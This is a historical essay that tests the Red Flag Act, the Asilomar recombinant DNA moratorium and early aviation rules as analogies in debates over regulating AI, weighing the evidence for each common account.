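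The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* exempted vehicles under three tons from all these rules, provided they gave off no smoke or visible vapour and drew no more than one other vehicle. The law treated them as carriages. They had to carry a lamp at night and a bell or something similar. The Act limited them to 14 miles an hour but let the Local Government Board set a lower limit, and the Board chose 12. The Act came into force on 14 November 1896, and drivers celebrated with a run from London to Brighton.

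Heavy engines stayed under the old limits. In *Cooper v Hawkins* (1903), judges were still deciding whether the 1865 speed limits applied to an engine owned by the Crown, and ruled that they did not.

Petrol cars began arriving in Britain from France and Germany in small numbers in the early 1890s, so the 4 mph speed limit and the rule that someone walk ahead of the vehicle affected them on British roads for about five years. The law could have discouraged people from building cars for longer, roughly ten years from the mid-1880s. The requirement to carry a flag was dropped about seven years before the first petrol car was built.

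### Did the law hold back British car makers?

The best scholarly support for the tale comes from Foreman-Peck's *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*. The paper is mainly about why petrol engines beat steam and electric ones, but he also argues that the British rules markedly reduced the incentive to invent until 1896. Few entrepreneurs will invest in a product that the law keeps off the market unless they can already see who would buy it, so firms abroad have a lead by the time the law changes.

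Events around the repeal fit his argument. British engineers were experimenting with engines, and F. R. Simms held the British rights to Daimler's, but nobody had tried to make cars commercially. Harry Lawson registered the British Motor Syndicate in November 1895, and its first manufacturing subsidiary, the Daimler Motor Company, followed two months later. Shaw-Lefevre had already introduced his bill, but Parliament had not yet passed any reform, so it looks as if investors moved as soon as they could see the law would change. But a petrol car had also just won the race from Paris to Bordeaux and back, which might have attracted them anyway.

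The argument is much weaker for the years before about 1885. Foreman-Peck himself says that light steam cars had to wait for liquid fuel, better metals and rubber tyres, which were not all available until towards the end of the century. France and Germany had no car industry in the 1870s either. If the law deprived Britain of a lead, it probably did so in the decade before 1896, rather than over the full thirty years that people telling the story often quote.

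In a rival account from business history, the Act was unimportant and the slow start was mostly due to the habits of British engineers, who favoured traditional practice, individualism and technical quality over production methods and the market. Other causes in this account are that the large engineering firms mostly stayed out of the industry, and that cheap coal and efficient steam engines gave people less reason to develop oil engines. The account also covers the lack of a market as big as America's, but that would not explain why France did so much better.

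Foreman-Peck counted the firms that began making cars in four countries between 1895 and 1904, using a database compiled by Masahiro Hayafuji. He also gives some output figures, but none for Britain or Germany.

| Country | Petrol | Steam | Electric | All entrants, 1895–1904 | Cars made in 1900 | Cars made in 1904 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 426 | 133 | 71 | 630 | 4,192 | 21,692 |
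| Britain | 294 | 20 | 20 | 334 | not given | not given |
| France | 292 | 9 | 21 | 322 | about 5,800 | about 16,900 |
| Germany | 80 | 2 | 12 | 94 | not given | not given |

Britain had slightly more entrants than France and more than three times as many as Germany, where the petrol car was invented. The number of new British petrol-car firms peaked in 1901, the same year as in France and Germany. Whatever its other effects, the old law did not stop many British firms from entering the industry within five years of its repeal.

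The counts begin in 1895, so they are little help in judging the law's effect before 1896. They are also counts of firms, not cars. Many of the 630 American entrants cannot have lasted, since only 178 manufacturers made all the American cars of 1904. A country could have hundreds of small workshops that each made a few cars and still be well behind. Measuring how much the law held back the industry would require British output figures for these years and a good estimate of what output would have been without the law.

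Comparing countries does not easily isolate the law's effect either. Around 1900, France had the strongest demand for cars in the world, but this could be due to either its lack of prohibitions or its good roads. German rules on cars were mild by British standards. In Bavaria in 1902, for example, only cars weighing more than four tonnes fully loaded needed special permission. Yet the German industry was slow to develop and few firms entered it, which Foreman-Peck links to officials who thought the railways provided all the transport the country needed.

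The American example suggests that a country can catch up after a late start. The United States made fewer cars than France in 1900, when American roads outside the cities were poor, but more than France by 1904. If British firms were still behind some years after the repeal, their methods explain this better than a law that no longer applied to them.

Foreman-Peck, however, thinks the restrictions continued after 1896. French motor races were public tests of new designs, and their average speed rose from 11.8 miles an hour in June 1895 to 30.8 in March 1900, though over different distances. British drivers could legally go no faster than 14 miles an hour. He takes this gap as a sign that the law was still holding back British development. That makes sense, because makers learn from driving their cars hard, but his argument concerns a speed limit that almost nobody who tells the tale mentions.

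The two explanations conflict less than they seem to because each best fits a different period. The law is a good explanation for why Britain had almost no car makers before 1895, and engineering habits may explain why later firms did not do better. Foreman-Peck adds that vested interests and safety rules also held back electricity and the telephone in Britain. A. J. Mundella, a former minister, made much the same point in the Commons in 1896. If both men are right, the Locomotive Acts were part of a British tendency to regulate new industries tightly. But conservative engineering could also have slowed several industries at once, so this pattern does not favour either explanation.

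Without the 1865 Act, engines would probably have stayed under the Home Secretary's orders, which kept them off the roads by day, so the Act may have been an improvement for farmers with traction engines. By the early 1890s, the obvious alternative was to pass the 1896 reform a few years sooner, and here the law's critics have a fair case. A one-ton carriage was plainly different from a 14-ton engine. Once ministers took the matter up, they moved quickly, and the reform became law 14 months after Shaw-Lefevre's first bill, despite a change of government.

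The Red Flag Act's most likely harm to Britain was the loss of a few years' head start in the decade before 1896. Nobody has shown how much that head start was worth, or how many accidents the low speed limits prevented.

### Railways, horses and the steam coaches

The claim that the railway and horse-drawn transport industries got the Act passed dates back to at least 1930. That year, *Carrying a Red Flag*, a New Zealand newspaper report, quoted an engineer who told an official commission that steam vehicles were carrying passengers between London, Birmingham and Bristol at 20 miles an hour in 1830, until the railways forced the Red Flag Act on the country.

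The Red Flag Act of 1865 came too late to have ended the steam coach services of the 1830s. Walter Hancock's coach was carrying passengers around London at 15 to 20 miles an hour in 1834, according to the Solicitors Journal, and there were no speeding laws until the 1860s. Foreman-Peck describes these carriages as heavy and hard to manoeuvre, and says Hancock's service between the City and Paddington ran for only a few months in 1833.

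Tolls are a more plausible cause, since turnpike trusts could make a steam coach unprofitable by charging it heavily. Parliament capped tolls on locomotives in 1861, presumably because people had complained about them. But the cap is poor evidence of what closed a coach service nearly thirty years earlier, and the machines' own faults may be enough to explain the closure.

The lobbying claim has thin support in recent tellings. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a student note in the Washington University Law Review, says that powerful lobbies pushed for strict limits, but cites a column published in The Independent in 2015, 150 years after the event. Nobody argued the railways' case in the 1865 debates. The Earl of Caithness, who had driven an engine 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groats, mentioned railways only to show that horses got used to trains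 running beside the road.

The debates don't rule out pressure from lobbyists, who could have worked without leaving a trace in Hansard. But the bill's sponsors were trying to help the people who used the engines, and the MP who tried to defeat it at its final stage in the Commons thought it too lenient (Hansard). Leaving the Home Secretary's powers unchanged would have better served a railway company that wanted steam engines off the roads.

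Horse interests did oppose the reform in 1896. One Irish MP, Dr Tanner, told the Commons he had overheard his cabman ask a constable not to let Tanner vote for "those blessed autos", and another feared the reform would harm Irish horse breeding. Tanner dropped his opposition at the end of the debate, and the bill passed.

### The tale in the argument over AI

A 2024 AEI post says that flag-bearers walked ahead of motor cars in both Europe and the United States in the late nineteenth century. In England, where the story comes from, the flag was no longer required by then. The post cites no American law, and Chaplin told the Commons in 1896 that Americans were already making wide use of motor vehicles that British law kept from the public.

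AEI's argument that lawmakers were really guarding against runaway horses does not quite fit the debates of 1865. MPs were thinking about the machines that existed then, and their rules suited those machines fairly well. Problems arose later, when a different kind of machine fell under the same definition. That is a good reason to review definitions as technology changes, whether or not Britain lost an industry.

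Lindsey makes this point about definitions too, and it is the soundest part of the argument. But Lindsey also uses the Act as a warning about California's SB 1047, writing that a three-decade delay lost Britain its early lead over France, Germany and the United States, and that the costs of the rules far outweighed their benefits. Lindsey warns that regulators who clamp down "too hard, too early" may do more harm than the technology would have done.

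Lindsey takes most of this back in a footnote, writing that proving this view of the Act correct is "beyond the scope of this Note" and that it is enough for the argument that people have held the view since before the Act passed. But to show that the law's costs outweighed its benefits, Lindsey needs evidence of the damage itself, not just a widespread belief in it. One of the footnote's sources is the Commons debate of April 1865, when Britain had no motor industry.

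The note also makes two small errors. It says that the 1865 Act introduced the world's first numerical speed limits, but the 1861 Act had already set limits of 10 and 5 mph. It also says that the 1896 Act repealed the flag requirement, which had ended in England in 1878, so the law looks absurd for longer than it was. Lindsey also retells a disputed story that Lord Winchelsea tore up a red flag to start the run to Brighton in 1896, 18 years after English law stopped requiring one.

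Lindsey's own criticism of SB 1047 also weakens the comparison with the Red Flag Act. The Locomotive Acts went wrong because their definition came to cover more and more vehicles that nobody had considered. SB 1047 had the opposite flaw. Lindsey complains that cheaper computing would have let more and more powerful models escape its definition. A bill that covers less of a technology over time is unlikely to stifle it in the way the tale describes.

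The 1896 debates are more useful to people arguing over American AI law today, particularly those who object to each state having different rules. According to Hansard, a committee on traction engines had heard of a man who drove his engine through several counties and received six summonses for breaking their different rules. When an MP proposed letting counties regulate cars on their own roads, T. W. Russell replied for the government that a car might cross three counties in a day, and the Commons rejected the idea. Mundella had asked for one uniform system, with rules on speed and wheels that officials could change "according to the development of the invention". Parliament gave him most of that, but it set the 14 mph maximum in the Act itself, so only another Act could raise it.

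## Asilomar and the scientists who paused their own research

Unlike the Red Flag Act, which Parliament imposed on others, the Asilomar story is about biologists who paused their own experiments and wrote their own safety rules. The usual account is broadly accurate, but people who tell it tend to leave out how little the scientists stopped, who made the rules binding, and what later tests showed about the danger.

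Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, helped organise a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that he told the audience people remember the original conference in three competing ways. Some see it as a model of self-governance, some as a needless disruption of science, and others as an elitist attempt to escape regulation. The first view appeals to people who want AI developers to pause, the second to people who think AI fears are overblown, and the third to people who do not trust developers to write their own rules.

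### What the biologists feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources. To make it, they use enzymes that each cut DNA at a particular sequence. Some of these enzymes leave short overhanging ends, so any two pieces cut with the same enzyme will stick together, even if one came from a frog and the other from a bacterium. To copy a gene, a scientist joins it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and puts the ring into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the gene whenever it divides, and it may also make the protein that the gene codes for, which is how drug companies make insulin.

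Most researchers used the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in animals. If somebody put SV40 genes into *E. coli* and the bacteria escaped, they might carry cancer genes into people. Berg's group held back from this experiment in 1971, and in 1972 one of its students, Janet Mertz, gave up work that would have made her the first person to clone a gene. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, argues that their caution left an opening for others.

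In March 1973 Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer, at the University of California, San Francisco, joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and grew the result in *E. coli*. Boyer described the experiment at a conference that June. The method was so simple that younger scientists in the audience worried about what others would try next, so the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee.

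### A pause on two kinds of experiment

*Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) lists four requests in the committee's letter, which appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The committee asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment: those that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria. It also asked them to think carefully before splicing animal DNA into bacteria. It asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of American biomedical research, to set up a committee to study the risks and write guidelines. Finally, it called for an international meeting of scientists to decide how to proceed.

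The pause never stopped all genetic engineering. Researchers could still splice most bacterial genes, and they could splice frog genes if they considered it first. The pause lasted seven months, until the Asilomar conference replaced it with graded rules.

The moratorium seems to have held. Yi describes a breach of the later guidelines in detail but mentions no breach of the moratorium. Complying was fairly easy, because only a handful of laboratories in the world could do the experiments, and Berg, Cohen and Boyer had all signed the letter. Some Europeans were still suspicious. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zurich, recalled in 1975 that a colleague had accused the Americans of running a "closed shop", in which they would pursue their own promising results while a moratorium kept everyone else out.

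### The meeting and its rules

Estimates of how many people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 range from 140 to 155. The historian Christoffer Leber gives the higher figure in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (2025), and counts 16 journalists, three lawyers and one medical ethicist among those present. Nearly a third of the participants came from outside the United States, including 35 scientists from Europe. Merck and General Electric sent researchers. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that few women attended, and nobody from China or the global South.

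The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who belonged to the left-wing group Science for the People. He proposed discussing eugenics and who should control the direction of research, and they did not invite him. The meeting was to be about laboratory safety, and at the opening session David Baltimore, another MIT biologist, ruled out discussing the genetic engineering of human beings and the military use of gene splicing.

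Even that was hard to settle, because nobody had data. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter calling for the pause, but now he heckled from the floor that nobody could even measure the risks. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky asked more politely, in a passage that opens Fredrickson (1991), *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, how anyone could find out what the hazards were without experimenting, and so taking some risk.

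The scientists adopted two principles, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, a review of laboratory rules. Containment should be an essential part of an experiment's design, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment.

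| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only |
| Moderate | Gloves, safety cabinets, filters on vacuum lines, air pressure kept lower than outside |
| High | Air locks, clothing changes and showers, treatment of air and waste before release |

The scheme combined physical barriers with biological containment, which meant using bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory if the barriers failed. A few experiments, such as those with genes from the most dangerous microbes, stayed off limits.

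### From promise to guidelines

An NIH committee made up mostly of biomedical researchers turned the scheme into guidelines. At a public hearing, critics asked for more non-scientists in the process and for rules that also covered privately funded work, but the NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976 largely as its experts had recommended.

*Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), a post on the blog Making Science Public, describes the Asilomar scientists as having made a promise specific enough for the NIH to adopt as a rule. But the NIH enforced its guidelines through funding, so a university that broke them could lose its grants, while a company that took no grants could ignore them.

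In 1977 members of Congress introduced several bills to close this gap. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to regulate the work in private as well as public laboratories. Many biologists, Cohen prominent among them, lobbied against the bills, and new evidence suggested that the risks were smaller than scientists had feared. Kennedy withdrew his support that autumn, and none of the bills became law.

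The NIH began to relax its guidelines in December 1978. The revised version put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted special precautions. By then scientists had learned that ordinary animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so a stray piece of animal DNA was unlikely to do anything inside *E. coli*.

Rivalry between countries also helped loosen the rules. In 1976 the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading scientists, advised Western European governments to follow the American guidelines, which it considered as strict as any rules needed to be. In December 1977 its executive secretary, John Tooze, told an NIH hearing that the American rules on viral DNA were too strict. The *New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing studies that these rules delayed in the United States.

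Weeks later, the NIH and EMBO brought virologists together at Ascot, in England. The virologists concluded that cloning a virus's DNA was no more dangerous than working with the virus, and the NIH adopted most of their recommendations. EMBO then urged European governments to loosen their rules, since stricter ones would put their biologists "at a disadvantage". Cassata and de Chadarevian describe how a high-security laboratory in Heidelberg, planned at the height of the alarm, soon became obsolete.

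Both the evidence and the rivalry favored relaxing the rules, so it is hard to say which had more influence. Regulators might have relaxed them on the evidence alone. But EMBO wanted lighter rules before it had the results of its own safety tests, and it designed those tests partly to get the rules relaxed.

### How far the scientists governed themselves

The first of Campos's three memories is right that scientists acted first. They raised the alarm about their own work without any politician asking them to, and they accepted limits on experiments that some of them badly wanted to do. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, later described the conference as the start of "an exceptional era for science".

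The term "self-regulation" is less accurate for what followed. American scientists wrote the rules, but a government agency enforced them. Britain went further by including laboratory workers and representatives of the public in its Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which judged experiments case by case. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) nonetheless treats the first NIH guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves effectively.

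A San Francisco laboratory broke the NIH rules while racing to clone the insulin gene. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher there, used a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. He thought it was cleared for use. The laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones, though it later destroyed them. The university investigated only after rumours spread. A writer who spent that period in Boyer's laboratory, also at San Francisco, found young scientists competing so hard that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

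The breach hurt nobody, and a single breach does not discredit a new system. But it happened within a year of the guidelines, in one of the leading laboratories, just as the commercial potential was becoming clear.

### Whether the pause was needless

The second memory has a good deal of support if a needless rule is one that guards against a danger that never existed. The clearest example is EMBO's safety test, in which researchers put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into plasmids and measured how well the spliced molecules infected mouse cells. None was as infectious as ordinary polyoma DNA, and most were much less infectious. Laboratories have since cloned genes for fifty years without causing the epidemic people feared in 1974.

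This was largely a *false alarm*, a danger that people feared or regulated and that turned out to be small or absent. But the tests covered particular viruses in a weakened laboratory strain, so they do not show that every possible experiment is safe. Nobody could have known in 1974 how large the danger was, and the signatories had asked for the research that eventually cleared most of the work.

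If the danger was tiny, the usual defence of Asilomar is also weaker. The research would probably have been safe without the moratorium, so fifty years without an accident are no evidence that the pause worked.

The precautions forced some scientists to travel. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist, took his insulin experiments to Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratories, because they had the strictest containment. Genentech, the company that Boyer co-founded in 1976, changed its method instead. The guidelines addressed the risks of unknown fragments of natural DNA, so Genentech's collaborators built an insulin gene from chemicals. By September 1978 the company's bacteria were making human insulin, four years after the letter and only two years after the guidelines. Arthur Riggs, one of those collaborators, later said that the controversy had changed their plan.

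Insulin might have arrived a little sooner without the rules, but it is hard to argue that they stifled the industry. They had more effect on who won. Yi suggests that Genentech may have beaten its rivals only because the rules made natural genes so awkward to use. Mertz and Berg's group had already lost their lead by being cautious, and the rewards went to people who took up the method they had held back from using. Their experience is a more discouraging precedent than the conference for anyone who wants a single laboratory to stop on its own.

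### The charge of an elite manoeuvre

Berg gave the critics some of their best evidence. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes him warning that if the recommendations looked self-serving, the scientists risked having standards imposed on them. "We must start high and work down," he said. Cobb also writes that most participants accepted reform because they feared harsher federal rules.

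The scientists at Asilomar also kept large subjects off the agenda. Scientists and the public had been arguing since the 1960s about cloning, eugenics and the remaking of human beings, according to Brandt, who studies German and American debates. In *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (2025), Brandt presents the conference as the moment when that argument narrowed to laboratory safety. Outside the conference, the wider argument soon resumed. In West Germany it returned in the late 1970s and 1980s, mixed up with test-tube babies and embryo research. Molecular biologists complained that the public was confusing separate issues, though some of the wilder ideas had come from scientists.

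The conference also left out biological weapons, a subject that seemed closed because governments had recently agreed the Biological Weapons Convention. But the Soviet Union had begun a secret programme to develop such weapons, and Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar took part in the programme.

In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter, Stanford applied for a patent on their technique. The university's licensing office had taken the initiative, and Cohen said he would not profit personally. Two of their co-authors, John Morrow and Robert Helling, refused to sign away their claims as inventors. Morrow wrote to Berg about it a month before the conference. Berg feared that publicity would derail the discussion of safety, and he was probably right. When Helling asked Cohen about the patent during the meeting, Cohen refused to discuss it.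 Cobb thinks that if everyone had known, the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quick.

None of this breached the moratorium, which covered experiments, not patents. For two years, some of the scientists also worked under restrictions that their European colleagues thought excessive. The charge is fair if it means that the scientists wanted to keep the decisions in their own hands. They largely succeeded, partly because Congress passed no legislation on the research.

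Hurlbut, who studies how societies govern biotechnology, thinks this success had a downside. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) describes the "near-mythic" conference as a precedent whose main legacy is an approach in which scientists govern themselves to secure public trust. He argues that this may win them autonomy and public acquiescence for a while, but that it has ultimately bred distrust. Shobita Parthasarathy, in an editorial summarised in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), likewise suggests that the conference may have made scientists less able to take the wider public's concerns seriously. A claim about fifty years of public feeling is difficult to test, but the events around Boston allow a partial test.

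### What happened in Cambridge

In February 1976 Harvard placed a notice in a local newspaper's classified advertisements, inviting the public to a meeting about plans to "renovate" some laboratories. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA. The renovation was for a P3 laboratory, the second-highest of the NIH's four physical containment levels. Some Harvard biologists objected, and a weekly paper ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard". A secretary showed the story to the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci.

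Vellucci had been fighting the universities for years, and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) credits him with changing the debate by asking about sewers, when scientists at Asilomar had discussed laboratories as if they were sealed off from their surroundings. He remembered waking up as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River. Massachusetts gave its cities wide powers over public health, so Cambridge could forbid the research if it decided it was dangerous.

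In the summer of 1976 the city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed the Cambridge Experimental Review Board. Its members included clerical workers, physicians, neighbourhood leaders, a former mayor and a sociologist. Acting as a kind of citizens' court, they asked whether the research was safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt". In January 1977 they recommended allowing it under the NIH guidelines, with extra restrictions and health monitoring for laboratory workers. The council wrote these recommendations into law, banned the highest-risk experiments and set up a committee to supervise the universities.

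Scientists hated the ordinance. Baltimore wrote to MIT's provost that the city forbade work that the NIH allowed, and added, "We need to be cloning now." But the ordinance also bound companies, which neither the conference nor the NIH had done.

Companies were at first inclined to avoid places with local protests or regulation. Genentech's general counsel recalled choosing industrial South San Francisco because people were marching in Berkeley. When Biogen, whose founders included Harvard and MIT scientists, looked for an American site in 1980, an investor warned against Cambridge and its biohazard committee. Biogen chose Cambridge anyway, because its American advisers wanted to be near the two universities. The firm's Swiss finance chief reported that Cambridge had stricter rules than elsewhere but that "the battle has been fought", while nobody knew what the neighbouring towns would do.

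Biogen even helped to revive the law. The council had accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978, and the firm's enquiry revealed the mistake. Biogen then negotiated new rules for large-scale work. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but refused to apply for a new permit every year, because the city could then shut a building on which the firm was about to spend millions of dollars. The council passed the revised ordinance by eight votes to one in April 1981, with Vellucci against.

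The Genetics Institute, another company, learned the same lesson. It first tried neighboring Somerville, which had no rules. Two hundred residents came to a meeting in early 1981, and the town looked ready to ban the work. The company then tried Boston, where hundreds turned out to question it and the city wrote rules much like those of Cambridge. In 1982 it moved to Cambridge. Vellucci told its chief executive in private that he would "roast" the company at the hearing but wanted it in Cambridge for the jobs and taxes.

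By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules on recombinant DNA. Many adopted them to attract companies, long after most people had stopped worrying. From about 1990 an industry association promoted a model ordinance based on that of Cambridge, and in 2009 it began rating towns from bronze to platinum by how ready they were for biotechnology. Banks and landlords also wanted proof that the city had approved a laboratory, because a specialised one cost up to four times as much as an ordinary office and was hard to use for anything else.

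Scheffler concludes that local rules enabled the industry instead of hindering it. The evidence for part of this is strong. Internal letters show that Biogen weighed its options and preferred settled rules to uncertainty, and the Genetics Institute's moves show how damaging uncertainty could be. This explains why companies picked Cambridge over Somerville.

Local regulation does not explain why so many companies wanted to be near Boston in the first place. Biogen's advisers said that being close to Harvard and MIT was key, and that in practice this meant Cambridge. The city also had an empty site left over from a cancelled NASA project, and a new tax limit gave every town in Massachusetts a reason to attract business. The San Francisco Bay Area, where companies avoided regulation, became just as famous for biotechnology, and in 1982 the *New York Times* credited its rapid early growth to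 looser rules. Most of the ninety ordinances followed the industry's growth, so they cannot have started it. The Boston cluster is good evidence that a strict local rule need not drive an industry away, but weaker evidence that the rule drew it in.

Leber argues that journalists, activists and the historians who recorded the controversy as it happened exaggerated the episode into a myth of public participation. It is also doubtful that this was the first municipal effort to regulate the technique, since Scheffler credits Ann Arbor, Michigan, with that.

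These events support Hurlbut's argument reasonably well. The fiercest opposition in 1981 came from places where scientists had offered only reassurance. One Somerville alderman asked how residents should feel about a technique that had frightened the experts five years earlier. In Cambridge, where ordinary residents had sat on the review board, nobody came to oppose Biogen's expansion in May 1982. A few weeks later, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company's president had to sample water from the sewers and answer to the city, but the new plant opened the next year. Jobs may have calmed people as much as the board did, and two or three towns are a small sample.

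### Asilomar as a model for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that later called for an AI pause, invited researchers to a conference at the same site. They produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 statements that each had the support of at least 90 per cent of participants. Researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI endorsed the principles, and California's legislature passed a resolution supporting them in 2018.

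The Asilomar name invites a comparison with 1975, but the AI principles are less specific than what the biologists produced. The biologists ranked experiments by risk and attached a precaution to each rank, while the AI principles are mostly broad aims. One states that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another states that systems able to improve themselves should be under strict control measures, without specifying the systems or the measures. Making Science Public observes that a regulator can turn a specific promise into a rule, but not a mere request that others act. Its example is the 2025 anniversary meeting, which produced 27 "entreaties", but the point applies at least as well to the AI principles.

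The institute's March 2023 letter was more specific. The signatories, eventually more than 30,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly.

No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman said that April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched a rival AI company four months after the letter appeared. His move resembles Stanford's 1974 patent, though Stanford was at least seeking to profit from work its scientists had already done.

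### Has society paused other technologies?

To show that a pause was possible, the signatories wrote that society "has hit pause" on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects. They gave four examples in a footnote: human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics.

Human cloning is the best of the four examples. After scientists announced Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private researchers to hold off. Many countries then outlawed it, though the United States never passed a general ban. Nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. But this is a lasting prohibition, unlike a six-month halt, and it was easy to keep because few people wanted cloned children and the procedure was dangerous.

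Most countries forbid germline changes, which alter a person's DNA in ways that pass to their descendants, and a series of international summits has opposed them, most recently in 2023. Some have been made anyway. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. Clinics in countries without rules also sell "three-person IVF", which gives a child a small amount of DNA from a third person. The United States prohibits the procedure, but a 2026 investigation by the news site STAT found that it had become routine in the fertility tourism business.

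Gain-of-function research gives viruses new abilities to study how dangerous they might become. In October 2014 the American government suspended funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. It exempted some projects, and lifted the suspension in December 2017 after creating a review process. Like the NIH guidelines, the pause worked by withholding public money, so it did not bind private or foreign laboratories.

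Eugenics, the attempt to improve the human race by controlling who has children, does not belong on the list because nobody paused it. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, some as late as the 1970s, and opinion turned only after immense harm. Even then, the idea kept distinguished supporters. Brandt describes how Hermann Muller, a Nobel-winning geneticist, proposed in 1959 that people of exceptional ability be cloned so that society could have more Einsteins and Lincolns.

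The signatories of the 2023 letter quoted the Asilomar AI Principles but left out the closest precedent, the 1974 moratorium. The moratorium was brief and voluntary, covered experiments that scientists were keen to do, and ended with rules. It also had advantages that the 2023 letter lacked. Its signatories included the leaders of the work in question, the list of forbidden experiments was short, and a single agency funded most of the research.

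Timing was another advantage. In 1974 Genentech did not exist and nobody had made money from recombinant DNA. Cobb concludes that people should debate a technology before it becomes commercial, because afterwards it is too late to do much. Berg later noted that many scientists had since moved from public institutions to private companies. AI was already a business in 2023, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 to paying customers eight days before the date on the pause letter.

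## Early aviation rules and the safety of flying

In the 1920s American aircraft makers and would-be airlines asked the federal government to regulate them, whereas the biologists at Asilomar wrote their own rules, partly to stop politicians from writing them. People debating AI regulation draw three lessons from aviation's history: that flying flourished because nobody regulated it early, that the industry won the public's trust by asking for rules, and that a strong regulator made flying safe.

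Chisholm's question about the Wright brothers and today's regulators draws on the idea that early aviation was free from regulation. Yann LeCun's argument is about timing. Fortune (2023) reports him saying that asking people to discuss AI safety now is like asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which nobody had invented yet. In CoinGeek's report, he compares regulating AI to regulating jet airlines in the mid-1920s. In *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he predicts that AI will become safe through "iterative refinement", as cars and aeroplanes did.

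A Fortune commentary on reporting AI incidents comes closest to the moral about trust. It compares today's AI to early aviation and warns that companies that skimp on safety may need years to win back customers.

Calls for a strong regulator are easier to find. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) offered aviation's tight rules and safety procedures as a model. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (10 June 2026), calling for rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft and pilots. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

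### Flying before federal rules

Governments began regulating flight early. Britain passed its first Aerial Navigation Act in 1911, and Connecticut began requiring pilots to hold licences the same year. In 1919 the victors of the First World War agreed a convention in Paris that set common rules for international flying, and Britain wrote it into law in 1920. The United States helped draft the convention but did not join because the convention was tied to the League of Nations. Seyer (2014), in *Regulating a Global Technology within the American Federalist System*, traces the eventual American law to that convention, to the constitutional split between federal and state powers, and to the experience of pilots along the Canadian border.

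The federal government had no aviation rules of its own until 1926, more than twenty years after the Wright brothers first flew. The University of Kansas' *'Sovereign Skies' details America's battle to enact civil aviation policy* (2021) describes how a local pilot, Herbert Fahy, ignored requests to stay away from a speech by President Harding. He circled over the crowd and drowned Harding out, and nobody had the power to stop him. The same plane crashed two weeks later and killed his passenger.

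This freedom had some benefits. After the war the army sold thousands of training planes cheaply, and "barnstormers", pilots who toured the country selling rides, gave many Americans their first sight of an aircraft. Johnson (2011), in *Taking Off*, a history of American aviation between the wars, notes that barnstormers also built up a pool of people who could fly.

But they didn't build an industry. Johnson describes William Boeing's company making aircraft by hand in a barn with fewer than a dozen employees. Airlines often owned four or five planes. One line carried 1,200 passengers across Tampa Bay in 1914 and closed when the tourists went home. Dozens of later attempts at passenger service also failed. Crashes were so common that many towns banned flying circuses. Nick Komons, an FAA historian, called the period the "chaos of laissez faire".

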